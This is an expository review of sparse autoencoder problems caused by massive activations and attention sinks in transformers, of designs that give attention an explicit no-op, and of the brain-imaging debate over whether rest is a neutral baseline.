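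The gain probably comes from freeing features to represent other information. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B used about 63 of their 64 active features on the dominant direction. But the repaired SAE also has an extra number to work with, the stored size of the removed part. When Delisle and Tan reduced its active features to 63 to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.

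Neither repair corrects the variance score. The retrained SAE for GPT-2 still leaves only 0.43% of the total variance unexplained but 13.7% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so researchers would still need to report the second figure.

The filtered features also have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one of the filtered top 50 does about a seventh as much damage, on average, as removing one of the original top 50. But a steering test suggests that the damage from removing the original features doesn't reflect what they do. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each top 50 and tried to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the features' values from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, or the reverse. With the filtered rankings, this worked 9.0% of the time in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen2.5 7B, while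 with the original rankings it never worked in any of the three. In Pythia-160M it never worked with either ranking, and in Gemma 2 2B it worked about 65% of the time with both.

### What the repair leaves unchanged

The Gemma 2 models gain little from repair because the dominant direction holds less of their variance and their top features already recur. The gain also depends on the layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without repair.

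The repair also makes little difference to sparse probing, a common test of whether features match human concepts. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise a text's topic, sentiment or emotion from 20 features. The repair changed average accuracy across four collections of texts by less than one percentage point in every model. The standard dictionaries evidently already contained useful features, and the classifiers could find them because they didn't choose features by how much damage removing them caused.

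The repair had mixed effects on automated interpretability scores. To produce a score, one language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the top 100 features, the repair raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B.

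The drop in Llama may not mean that its features got worse. Its tiles are active almost only at the BOS token, so it is easy to predict when they will be active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that these descriptions depend only on when a feature is active, not on its influence on the model's behaviour.

Most of the instability between runs also has some other cause. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recur after the repair, about the same as before. In the base version of DINOv2, an image model, one direction holds 96% of the variance. Setting that direction aside lowered the error outside it only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the share of all features that recurred fell from 28.8% to 16.6%.

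### Leaving out the tokens instead

Many researchers avoid part of the problem by leaving some tokens out of the training data. Lieberum and colleagues exclude BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, drops activations with extreme norms, though Delisle and Tan note that it doesn't specify the cutoff.

Whether dropping the first token is enough depends on where a model's massive activations are. Delisle and Tan recalculated the share of variance explained by the first principal component without the first position.

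| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping only the first token removes the dominance in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen2.5 7B, which also has massive activations at later tokens. Even in Llama, this works only if the text starts with a BOS token. SAE developers who use this method should therefore recalculate the share after dropping the tokens.

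Filtering by norm doesn't depend on token position. When Delisle and Tan tested *Qwen-Scope*'s SAEs for Qwen3 8B on all tokens, the unexplained share in the early and middle layers was 92 to 220 times larger outside the dominant direction than in total. Dropping every vector more than five times as long as the median removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered this ratio to about 1.03. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result in those layers, but in a late layer a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the ratio at about 4.

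However, an SAE trained this way can't handle the kinds of tokens that were filtered out of its training data. Delisle and Tan trained one for GPT-2 on norm-filtered activations and tested it on all tokens. Its squared error was 3.5 times that of always guessing the average activation. On ordinary tokens, it did as well as the SAE trained with the dominant direction set aside. In Qwen2.5 7B, the filtered SAE did worse even on ordinary tokens. It left 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, compared with 27.8% for the standard SAE and 23.6% for the one trained with that direction set aside.

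A researcher who only needs a better importance ranking can keep the training data unchanged and ignore the first position when measuring damage. In GPT-2, this raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%. It should help less in models like Qwen2.5 7B, for the same reason that dropping the first token helps less there.

### Dead features have a different cause

Constant activity can also spoil a dictionary by leaving many of its features dead, meaning that they never become active on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why this happens in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. With identical settings, almost none of the features were dead in an SAE trained on GPT-2, but 72% were dead in one trained on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

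They traced the difference to dimensions that have large, nearly constant values at every token. If μ is the average activation and $w_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature *i*, the feature's score before training splits into

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no input can make the score positive, so the feature stays at zero and receives no training signal. If it is large and positive, the feature is active on every token.

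Simon and colleagues measure the severity by γ, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that a share Φ(−*C*/γ) of features should start out dead for this reason, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The share is almost zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's value. TopK keeps only the highest-scoring features, which leaves many more dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the share of dead features well. The rank correlation was 0.82 when they counted only features whose scores are never positive, and 0.89 when they also counted features that TopK never selects.

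Subtracting the average from the activations cut the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. The same step can't fix the problem Delisle and Tan describe, because they had already subtracted the average in all their experiments. The two studies therefore identify different causes. The first is a constant offset at every token, which shifts the average but adds no variance, and the second is a huge value at a few tokens, which adds a lot of variance. The two problems can occur separately, since GPT-2 has almost no dead features but is among the models whose top features recur least.

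The closest link between the studies is Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations hold 99% of the variance. Even after Simon and colleagues subtracted the average activation, 73% of features were dead at the start of training, because only features aligned with those four directions could be selected to activate. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that all principal components have equal variance, removed the remaining dead features. In Qwen2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the dominant direction about as much as setting that direction aside did.

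### Features that respond to length

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, blame the way an SAE scores its features. A standard score is the length of the activation vector times the length of the feature's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A long vector therefore raises the scores of all features that point even roughly its way. But normalisation makes the model's own blocks nearly insensitive to that length. Naihin and Stambler replace the score with

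$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where *x* is measured from the decoder's constant, and training sets *a* and *b*. At *a* = 1 this is essentially the standard score, and at *a* = 0 the length has no effect. On layer 18 of Qwen3 8B, training settled on *a* ≈ 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance, but 55,789 of the 64,450 features in use in the standard SAE had no counterpart in the cosine version. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86% of those unmatched features' activity. Naihin and Stambler call these features norm detectors but concede that they may hold information the tests didn't cover. Classifiers using a single feature averaged 66.7% accuracy across eight probing tasks with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the cosine version.

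The cosine SAE doesn't always do better. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at recognising sentiment, and the cosine version's lead was only 3.4 points in Gemma 2 2B. The cosine version lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models with a different type of normalisation. The two SAEs had about equal automated interpretability scores.

Massive activations are an extreme case of long vectors, so this problem overlaps with the one Delisle and Tan found, but it is probably broader. At the same layer of the base version of Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan found that only about 0.8% of tokens had extreme norms, far fewer than the quarter of tokens on which the norm detectors were mostly active. Setting the dominant direction aside also didn't produce a similar gain in probing. With one feature per classifier, it changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, though on other models and tasks.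 Researchers could measure how much of the cosine version's advantage comes from massive activations by repeating the comparison without the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms.

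## Networks built with an explicit way to do nothing

Idle activity is hard to tell from computation partly because ordinary transformers have no explicit way to do nothing. An attention head with nothing to add must still attend to a real token, and the model often builds a massive activation that makes this token stand out. If a network had a dedicated mechanism for doing nothing, idling might show up in one known place, and interpreters could treat everything else as computation. Developers have built several such mechanisms, mainly to make models easier to train and compress, and their results show how much of the idle activity moves into the mechanism.

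### An extra term in the softmax denominator

The smallest change is to softmax itself. An extra term in the denominator lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Fu and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Miller as an early design of this kind. In the simplest version, *b* is 0, so the extra term is 1 and acts like an additional token whose score and value vector are both zero.

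Even with the extra 1 in the denominator, a head has to score the tokens well below zero to idle. Suppose again that a head finds no match and scores all eleven available tokens at 0. The extra 1 lowers each token's weight only from 1/11 to 1/12, so the head still adds 92% of the average value vector. If it scored each token at −4 instead, the tokens would together get about 17% of the attention.

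Another proposal from 2023, the clipped softmax of Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, allows attention weights of exactly 0. As Fesser and colleagues describe it, the model stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips them back to it. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1, a weight of 1/11 becomes 1.1 × 1/11 − 0.1 = 0. The head in the example then performs an exact no-op, which ordinary softmax almost rules out.

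OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a learned sink, meaning that each head learns its own *b*. With *b* = 4, eleven tokens that score 0 again share about 17% of the attention, and the head doesn't have to lower their scores. Because the extra term has no value vector, the head's output is exactly

$$o_i = (1-\alpha_{i\varnothing}) \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j, \qquad 1-\alpha_{i\varnothing} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}} - b\Big)$$

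Here $\alpha_{i\varnothing}$ is the extra term's share of the attention, $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ are the other weights rescaled to sum to one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is only approximate for a first-token sink, because it relies on that token's value vector being small. With a learned sink, an interpreter can be certain that the share $\alpha_{i\varnothing}$ contributes nothing.

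In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) study models that compute how much of each earlier layer's output to pass to each later layer. They add the extra 1 to softmax and give less weight to layers whose heads assign it an above-average share. Across three models, the largest activation was on average 82% lower than in versions with neither change. Because this comparison combines the effects of both changes, it doesn't show how well the share alone identifies layers with nothing to add.

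### Heads that keep using the first token

The extra term's share captures all idling only if heads stop using real tokens as sinks. They seem to stop in gpt-oss, where *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found no sinks on real tokens. But when Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, added a learned sink to every head of a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, it absorbed most of the sink-like attention in only some heads. In others, the first token remained the dominant sink. The model's perplexity didn't consistently improve, and the company MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design. Fu and colleagues note that the first token also attracts substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink.

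Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. The gpt-oss result comes from attention maps averaged over all layers, which could hide a few heads with strong sinks, while Lai and colleagues looked at heads individually.

The learned sink is also less flexible than the first token. Its score is the same at every position in every text, whereas the first token's score depends on the query, so a head can raise it for some tokens and lower it for others. Because the learned sink's score is fixed, its share of the attention tends to shrink as the text gets longer. With *b* = 4, a thousand tokens that score 0 would together get 95% of the attention. Heads may keep the first token as a sink for these reasons, although this is only a guess.

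Anyone interpreting a model with a learned sink therefore still has to look for real tokens that have both a high attention weight and a short value vector, as they would in a model without one.

### A gate on the head's output

An output gate leaves softmax alone and scales the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it, in the notation used here, as

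$$o'_i = \sigma(W_g h_i) \odot o_i$$

where $h_i$ is the normalised vector at token *i* and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can be a single number for each head or a separate number for every entry of the head's output.

They compared more than 30 variants and got the best results with a gate in this position. This gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. A different gate, used in the published test mentioned earlier, left the first token with far more attention.

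The single-number gate is much easier to read than the entry-by-entry version and performs almost as well. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.792, while the entry-by-entry version lowered it to 5.761. It added 1.6 million parameters, compared with 201 million for the entry-by-entry version.

Having fewer sinks doesn't by itself explain why a gated model performs better. In a 1-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues trained, gating reduced the share of sink heads from 54.11% to 0.51% and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.26 to 54.55. But their method, which reserves some dimensions for the first token and strengthens the sink, scored 54.60. The two methods' average scores differed by at most 0.05 points at all three learning rates the researchers tried.

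When the gate's value is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention map looks like. A value near one doesn't show that the head is active, because the output the gate lets through may itself be close to zero. Fu and colleagues warn that some tokens could still act as hidden gates alongside the explicit one.

We would expect this because the model computes the gate from the vector at token *i* alone, before the head has compared that token with any others. If a head looks for an earlier mention of a name, its gate will have the same value whether or not it finds one, unless an earlier layer has recorded at token *i* whether there is one. When the search fails, the head's attention still has to go somewhere harmless. A learned sink handles this case better because its share of the attention falls whenever some token matches well.

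Gate values are also hard to compare between heads, because a head with a gate of 0.3 and long value vectors can add more than a head with a gate of 0.6 and short ones. Fu and colleagues nevertheless use a head's average gate value as its importance score. In models without a gate, they use one minus the share of attention that goes to the sink. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20B and the gated Qwen3-Next all have some heads that are consistently open and many that are mostly closed, so heads still idle in networks that have an explicit way to do nothing.

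### Registers as a place for sinks

Registers give attention heads extra tokens to use as sinks, without changing the attention formula. Xiao and colleagues tried something similar in language models, adding a single learned token at the start of the text.

Fesser and colleagues compared registers and gates in large vision transformers, training three models of each design on ImageNet. They then tested how well a simple classifier could label every part of a picture from the model's patch vectors. On the ADE20K collection, where 1 would be a perfect match with the true regions, the score was 0.166 for the standard model, 0.187 with registers, 0.186 with an entry-by-entry gate and 0.200 with both. Every design named the main object with about 69% accuracy. The ADE20K gain from using both was nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that registers and gates help in partly different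 ways.

When a network has registers, researchers know where to find most of the sinks but not what they do. Most register sinks in DINOv2 giant look like no-ops, but a smaller group adds a shared update to many tokens. Excluding registers from an analysis because they are "only sinks" would discard both groups.

### What happened when a gate removed the no-ops

Fesser and colleagues also tested whether shared updates would move out of attention if the network had another route for them. They added a global pathway, which averages the tokens into one vector using learned weights and adds that vector to every token, scaled by a gate. Because this vector doesn't belong to any token, it can't become a sink.

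In their broadcast task, adding the global pathway alone changed little, and the second layer still gave the source token 0.699 of its attention. They then added a penalty on the part of the attention update that all tokens share. For example, if two tokens receive updates of 3 and 1, the shared part is 2, and the penalised ratio is 2² divided by the average of 3² and 1², or 0.8. With the penalty, attention to the source fell to 0.008. Removing the second layer's attention update then left the error at 0.365, while removing its global pathway raised the error to 1.654, so the penalty was evidently needed to make the network use the pathway.

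They next trained four vision transformers for 50 epochs each. The table shows sinks per image, ImageNet accuracy, and scores for labelling image regions in two datasets.

| Design | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
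| Gate and pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks about fortyfold. The penalised pathway reversed 86% of that increase or slightly more. The design with the fewest sinks of both kinds had the worst representations, so sink counts are again a poor guide to quality.

All these numbers are small compared with the 368 heads checked per image. Even in the gated model, only about 1% of heads had a broadcast sink. The drop in no-op sinks also depends on the counting rule, which requires 90% of tokens to give the sink at least half of their attention. When the rule required this of every token, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, which left little room for a drop. Broadcast sinks still increased under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

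Each row comes from a single training run, and both models with a pathway started with a different scaling of their attention and feed-forward blocks. The third model's low scores could therefore come from the pathway, the penalty or the initial scaling.

Fesser and colleagues conclude that making suppression explicit shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks, but they classify a sink by the length of its value vector and ignore the gate. The gate can shrink the update to almost nothing even when the value vector is long. According to Guo and colleagues, training shrinks a sink's value vector because the vector would otherwise do damage. A closed gate also prevents that damage, so some of the 3.80 "broadcast" sinks may be idle heads whose value vectors never had to shrink. Measuring each value vector's length after multiplying it by the gate would show how many.

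### Constant values that remain

Switching off heads also doesn't remove every constant from the residual stream. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that Qwen3-Next has no prominent massive activations, with a maximum of 38.5. Yet dimension 1572 is consistently larger than any other across tokens, much like the persistent dimension in gpt-oss.

The paper argues that these values work through normalisation, where one large entry shrinks all the others, so the model can use it to control the strength of the whole vector. In models that rely on this, the learned weights applied after normalisation are tiny for the dimensions that hold the large entries, for example 0.006 compared with an average of 1, so those entries contribute almost nothing themselves.

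If this is right, a gate after normalisation should make the large values less necessary. In a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, adding this gate reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430, which is still large, and slightly improved the prediction loss, from 1.957 to 1.951.

Networks with an explicit way to do nothing may replace one problem for sparse autoencoders with another, because a value that is large at almost every token is the kind of constant offset that Simon and colleagues linked to dead features.

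Researchers could test more directly whether a gate makes a network easier to interpret by training matched models with and without one, then comparing zero ablation with mean ablation in each. If the gate replaces constant activity, the two methods should agree more closely in the gated model.

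## The dispute over resting baselines in brain imaging

Brain imagers were arguing about what to subtract from a scan long before interpreters of neural networks had to choose between zero and an average as a baseline. A living brain is always active, so researchers can't tell from a single scan what reading a word does to it. They need a second scan for comparison, and many have used one of a person lying still with no task. The dispute is over whether rest is a neutral baseline or just another kind of activity.

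### What the scanners measure

The two main techniques measure nerve cell activity indirectly. Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the brain and can map blood flow, which rises where nerve cells become more active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) responds to the amount of oxygen in the blood. When a brain area briefly becomes more active, its blood flow increases more than its oxygen use, so the blood leaving it contains more oxygen. For example, if blood flow rises by 30% and oxygen use by 5%, an area that was extracting 40% of the oxygen delivered to it will extract about 32%, and the fMRI signal will rise.

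Unlike PET, ordinary fMRI can't measure blood flow and oxygen use in absolute units. Its signal also drifts over time, and Raichle and Snyder wrote in *A default mode of brain function* (2007) that nobody yet knew why. Because of these limits, researchers compare two states recorded close together. An fMRI "activation" is therefore always a difference between two conditions, and its meaning depends on both.

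### Cognitive subtraction

The logic of these comparisons predates brain scanners. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used differences in reaction time to estimate how long mental operations take. If people need 220 milliseconds to press a key when a light appears, and 300 milliseconds when they must first judge its colour, then the colour judgement is estimated to take 80 milliseconds.

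In the 1980s, cognitive psychologists who had joined PET teams applied the same reasoning to images. If a control condition involves processes *a* and *b*, and the task adds process *c*, then

$$(a+b+c)-(a+b)=c$$

and whatever is left in the subtracted image belongs to *c*. This is cognitive subtraction, and it depends on two premises. The control condition has to contain everything in the task except the process of interest, and adding that process has to leave all the others unchanged. Psychologists call the second premise pure insertion.

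A resting baseline violates the first premise in most experiments. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* explains why this matters to teams that map a patient's language areas before surgery. A patient who completes sentences also has to see, stay alert and respond. Subtracting a scan of the patient staring at a cross leaves much of that activity in the image, mixed with the language activity. The patient's mind may also wander during rest, and the researchers can't monitor those thoughts.

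Pure insertion can fail even with a well-matched control. Raichle and Snyder point out that judging the colour of a light could change how a person presses the key. If the press becomes 20 milliseconds slower, the judgement took only 60 of the 80 extra milliseconds. Researchers found signs of such changes by reversing the subtraction and looking for areas that were less active in the task than in the control. Some of these decreases were specific to one task, which suggested that the task had altered a process already under way.

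A decrease is ambiguous, however. Suppose a region's activity is 7 in one task and 10 in another. The first task may have suppressed it from a resting level of 10, or the second may have raised it from a resting level of 7. *Autobiographical memory and default mode network function in schizophrenia* credits this point to Gusnard and Raichle and follows their advice. The researchers compared cues that evoked personal memories with cues that didn't to find activations, and with a low-level baseline to find deactivations. The ambiguity is a good reason to include a resting condition in an experiment, even if activity at rest isn't zero.

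### Testing pure insertion

Karl Friston and colleagues objected in 1996 that imagers could test pure insertion instead of assuming it. They used a factorial design, varying two processes independently and scanning every combination. Their experiment combined two kinds of picture, objects and colours, with two tasks, viewing and naming. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test for a single brain region.

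| | Colours | Objects | Added by objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Naming | 10 | 17 | 7 |

A researcher who scanned only the two object conditions would subtract 12 from 17 and conclude that the region contributes 5 units to naming. But naming colours adds nothing to viewing them. Under pure insertion, naming would add nothing for objects either, and the last cell would be 12. The extra 5 units are an interaction, which means that the effect of one process depends on the presence of the other:

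$$(17-10)-(12-10)=5$$

Friston and colleagues reported that a region in the lower part of the temporal lobe responded to objects, and responded much more strongly when people were retrieving the objects' names. Researchers using simple subtraction would have misdescribed it as a naming area.

They proposed to measure a process by its average effect across contexts, which is 4.5 here, and to treat interactions as findings about how processes combine. This design is more demanding because it needs at least four conditions, and it works only for processes that a researcher can vary separately. Since all four conditions are tasks, it can show that naming changes the response to objects, but not whether a region at 10 is idle or busy.

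### A control condition busier than the task

This was a practical problem for memory researchers. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, helps form new memories, but it often seemed unresponsive in memory experiments. In 2001, Craig Stark and Larry Squire compared rest with several simple control tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even, and found that the medial temporal lobe was considerably more active during rest.

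Suppose its activity is 10 at rest, 7 during the digit task and 9 while a person studies new pictures. Studying pictures then raises the region's activity by 2 units compared with the digit task, but lowers it by 1 compared with rest. If activity during study had been 10, the comparison with rest would have shown no effect. In their scans, Stark and Squire found that using rest as the baseline could shrink the effect of a memory task, erase it or reverse its sign.

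Both subtractions in the example are arithmetically correct, but "no difference from rest" doesn't mean "no activity". A digit task isn't a true zero either, since it might suppress the region below its usual level. It is a better control for this purpose mainly because researchers know more about what people are doing during it.

The choice of baseline matters much less when a researcher compares two tasks directly. If *A* and *B* are the activity in two tasks and *R* is the baseline, then

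$$(A-R)-(B-R)=A-B$$

and the baseline cancels. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs* relies on this. The researchers used one of their own memory conditions as the baseline, called the choice somewhat arbitrary, and stressed that it didn't stand for zero activity. A second analysis with a different baseline gave the same results, as the algebra requires. So a claim that one kind of learning activates the hippocampus more than another can survive a poor baseline, while a claim that learning activates the hippocampus at all may not.

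Activity at rest may also be informative. *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences in memory* describes scans of 50 young adults who alternated between resting and simple tasks. Those whose medial temporal activity dropped most from rest to task did better on a later memory test, whether the task was judging numbers or detecting a checkerboard. General cognitive ability didn't explain the relationship.

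The title attributes the effect to rest, but the scans measured only the difference between rest and task. People with good memories might have had more activity at rest or less activity during the tasks. More activity at rest is somewhat more likely, because two quite different tasks gave the same result.

### Decreases in task after task

Early brain-imaging researchers mostly found increases in activity and had no reason to expect anything else. If a task contains everything in the control condition and something more, subtracting the control can't leave a negative number. Raichle and Snyder recall that their group noticed decreases by accident, even when subjects in the control condition lay with their eyes closed. One area in the middle of the parietal lobe showed decreases so often that they nicknamed it the "medial mystery parietal area".

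Shulman and colleagues made the first systematic study of these decreases in 1997. They pooled nine PET experiments with 132 participants, who passively viewed a picture in one condition and performed a task with it in the other. The increases depended on the task, but many of the decreases occurred in the same regions regardless of the task. These regions are the core of what researchers now call the default mode network, a set of regions typically more active at rest than during many externally directed tasks. The network includes the posterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus near the back of the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex at the front, and areas on the sides of the parietal lobes.

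Like any difference between two conditions, these decreases could come from either one. Tasks might suppress something the brain normally does, or rest might be a task of its own, with daydreaming or planning that activates these regions. In 1998 a journal rejected one of the group's papers over this ambiguity, after a referee objected that the decreases might be "actual activations in the so-called resting state". To answer the referee, the group needed a way to recognise activation without subtracting another condition.

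### A baseline defined by oxygen

They found one in the balance between oxygen supply and use. Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, used PET to measure the oxygen extraction fraction:

$$\text{OEF}=\frac{\text{oxygen used}}{\text{oxygen delivered}}$$

Oxygen delivery and oxygen use are both almost four times as high in grey matter as in white matter, but the ratio of use to delivery is nearly uniform across a resting brain. Since a brief activation increases delivery more than use, an activated area should have a lower ratio than the rest of the brain. Raichle and colleagues therefore defined the brain's average ratio as the baseline, so that an area below it counts as activated and an area above it as deactivated.

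They measured 13 regions from Shulman's study in two groups of 19 adults lying awake with their eyes closed. If rest activates these regions, their ratios should be low, but none differed significantly from the average. With the brain's average set to 1, the posterior cingulate and precuneus region shows the pattern most clearly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Blood flow | 1.374 | 1.278 |
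| Oxygen use | 1.397 | 1.345 |
| Oxygen extraction fraction | 1.010 | 1.035 |

This region used 35% to 40% more oxygen than average, but its blood supply was higher by almost as much. It therefore did not meet the group's definition of activation, even though it was very active.

A search of the whole brain also found no activated areas, but it found visual areas with ratios mostly 10% to 20% above average, which count as deactivated. In a third group of 11 people, opening the eyes to look at a cross increased blood flow in these visual areas but didn't significantly change it in the 13 regions. Raichle and colleagues infer that the visual areas are closer to their baseline when the eyes are open. So even by their own definition, lying with closed eyes isn't the baseline for the whole brain.

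The results for the 13 regions are less uniform than the summary suggests. The measurements can't all have been accurate to within about 3%, the figure Raichle and colleagues rely on to argue that they would have noticed any real activation. In the first group, a region of the left parietal lobe was 10% below average with a *p*-value of 0.07, which implies a margin of error of about 11%. The posterior cingulate and precuneus had a much smaller margin, about 4%.

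One region in the medial prefrontal cortex came close to contradicting the conclusion. Its ratio was 11% below average in the first group (*p* = 0.004) and 13% below in the second (*p* = 0.02). Neither *p*-value was below 0.0038, the threshold the paper uses to correct for testing 13 regions, but combining them by Fisher's method gives about 0.0008, which is. The region's blood flow was also below average, so this doesn't look like a typical activation, but the region is still poor evidence that rest activates nothing in the network.

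The definition has two further limits. First, it compares each area with the brain's own average, so it can't detect activity that rises everywhere at once. The average ratio was 0.40 in one group and 0.30 in the other, yet both count as baseline under the definition. Second, Raichle and Snyder note in a footnote that the ratio gradually returns towards its earlier level during sustained activation. Somebody who daydreamed steadily through the whole scan might therefore have had a normal ratio. The oxygen measurements are better evidence against brief bursts of activation at rest than against continuous mental activity.

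### Active without being activated

Raichle and colleagues used these results to distinguish tonic activity, which is an area's continuous work as part of the brain's normal state, from transient activation by a task. They called the continuous work the default mode of brain function. A task-related decrease would then be an interruption of that work.

They suggested that the posterior cingulate and precuneus continuously gather information about the surroundings, while the medial prefrontal cortex helps judge how much that information matters. An animal needs to notice a predator without first deciding to pay attention. The brain might temporarily reduce this watchfulness during a demanding task.

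Some other evidence fits the idea. In monkeys, nerve cells in the posterior cingulate and precuneus respond to large, bright, textured images even when the images are irrelevant to the animal's task, but not to small spots of light that the animal is watching. People with severe parietal damage that extends into this area may see single objects but not a whole scene. The oxygen measurements address only whether these regions are activated at rest. They don't test the idea, because a region could be continuously active for many reasons.

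In a review later in 2001, Gusnard and Raichle made the broader argument that the brain has a physiological baseline, which people reach by resting awake with closed eyes or passively viewing something simple. Many imaging researchers had assumed that an unoccupied brain would vary unpredictably, and had designed elaborate control tasks to avoid this. Gusnard and Raichle proposed that the regions where tasks regularly reduce activity offer clues to what the brain does at baseline.

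### The case against a privileged resting state

Morcom and Fletcher (2007), in *Does the brain have a baseline?*, rejected this argument almost entirely. They divided it into three claims and objected to each one and to their combination. The Neurocritic's *Resisting a Resting State* (2007), a blog post on the dispute, reproduces the central passages.

The first claim is that rest is an absolute baseline against which researchers should compare every other state. Morcom and Fletcher separate two meanings of "baseline". A physiological baseline is a fact about blood and oxygen, and they accept that the uniform oxygen balance is interesting. A processing baseline would be a neutral point for mental operations, and they see no reason to think rest is one. Rest is what people do when they are given no other task. Without a neutral point, task minus rest and rest minus task are the same comparison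 with opposite signs, and calling one an activation and the other a deactivation adds no information.

They then address the claim that resting activity must be important because there is so much of it. They agree that the brain's high energy use at rest shows that it is active, but deny that this makes resting activity special compared with activity during any task, or that energy use can reveal what the default mode is for.

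The third claim is that the same regions are consistently more active at rest. Morcom and Fletcher considered the evidence inconclusive, and questioned what would follow from it anyway. Raichle and Snyder cite two later analyses by independent groups that found a similar set of regions, so the pattern was already well supported and the first objection seems wrong. The second seems right, because consistency wouldn't make rest a baseline. If thousands of people hummed a tune in scanners, their scans would probably be consistent too.

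In their view, combining the claims doesn't help, because a state can use a lot of energy, have a uniform oxygen balance and produce a consistent pattern of activity, and still be one mental state among many.

Morcom and Fletcher's most effective argument is that even the advocates of rest had to turn to tasks to interpret it. To work out what the posterior cingulate and precuneus do at rest, Gusnard and Raichle cited experiments in which tasks involving spatial vision or emotion had increased activity there. Morcom and Fletcher call this "a telling inference" and conclude that if rest seems interesting, researchers should design tasks that separate its components. The Neurocritic adds that researchers should also separate the components of the network, since its frontal and parietal regions surely have different functions.

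### Two replies

In a point-by-point reply, Raichle and Snyder conceded that the baseline they had defined is a physiological reference point, not a behavioural one, and that it applies to PET but can't be applied directly to fMRI data. This removes much of the first disagreement, since Morcom and Fletcher had objected mainly to treating rest as a reference point for mental processes. It also means that researchers who subtract rest in an fMRI study can't cite the oxygen measurements to show that their result is measured from zero.

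Raichle and Snyder then argue that the important distinction is between intrinsic activity, which the brain sustains by itself, and evoked activity, which is a response to something. All brain areas have intrinsic activity, not just the default mode network. Rest is a convenient way to observe it, but researchers could also study people who are asleep or under anaesthesia.

They take intrinsic activity seriously partly because it uses so much energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Estimates suggest that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy supports communication between nerve cells, while responding to the demands of the moment may add as little as 0.5% to 1%. *From Anomalies to Essential Scientific Revolution?*, a philosophical paper on intrinsic activity, gives an upper limit of 5%, which hardly changes the argument.

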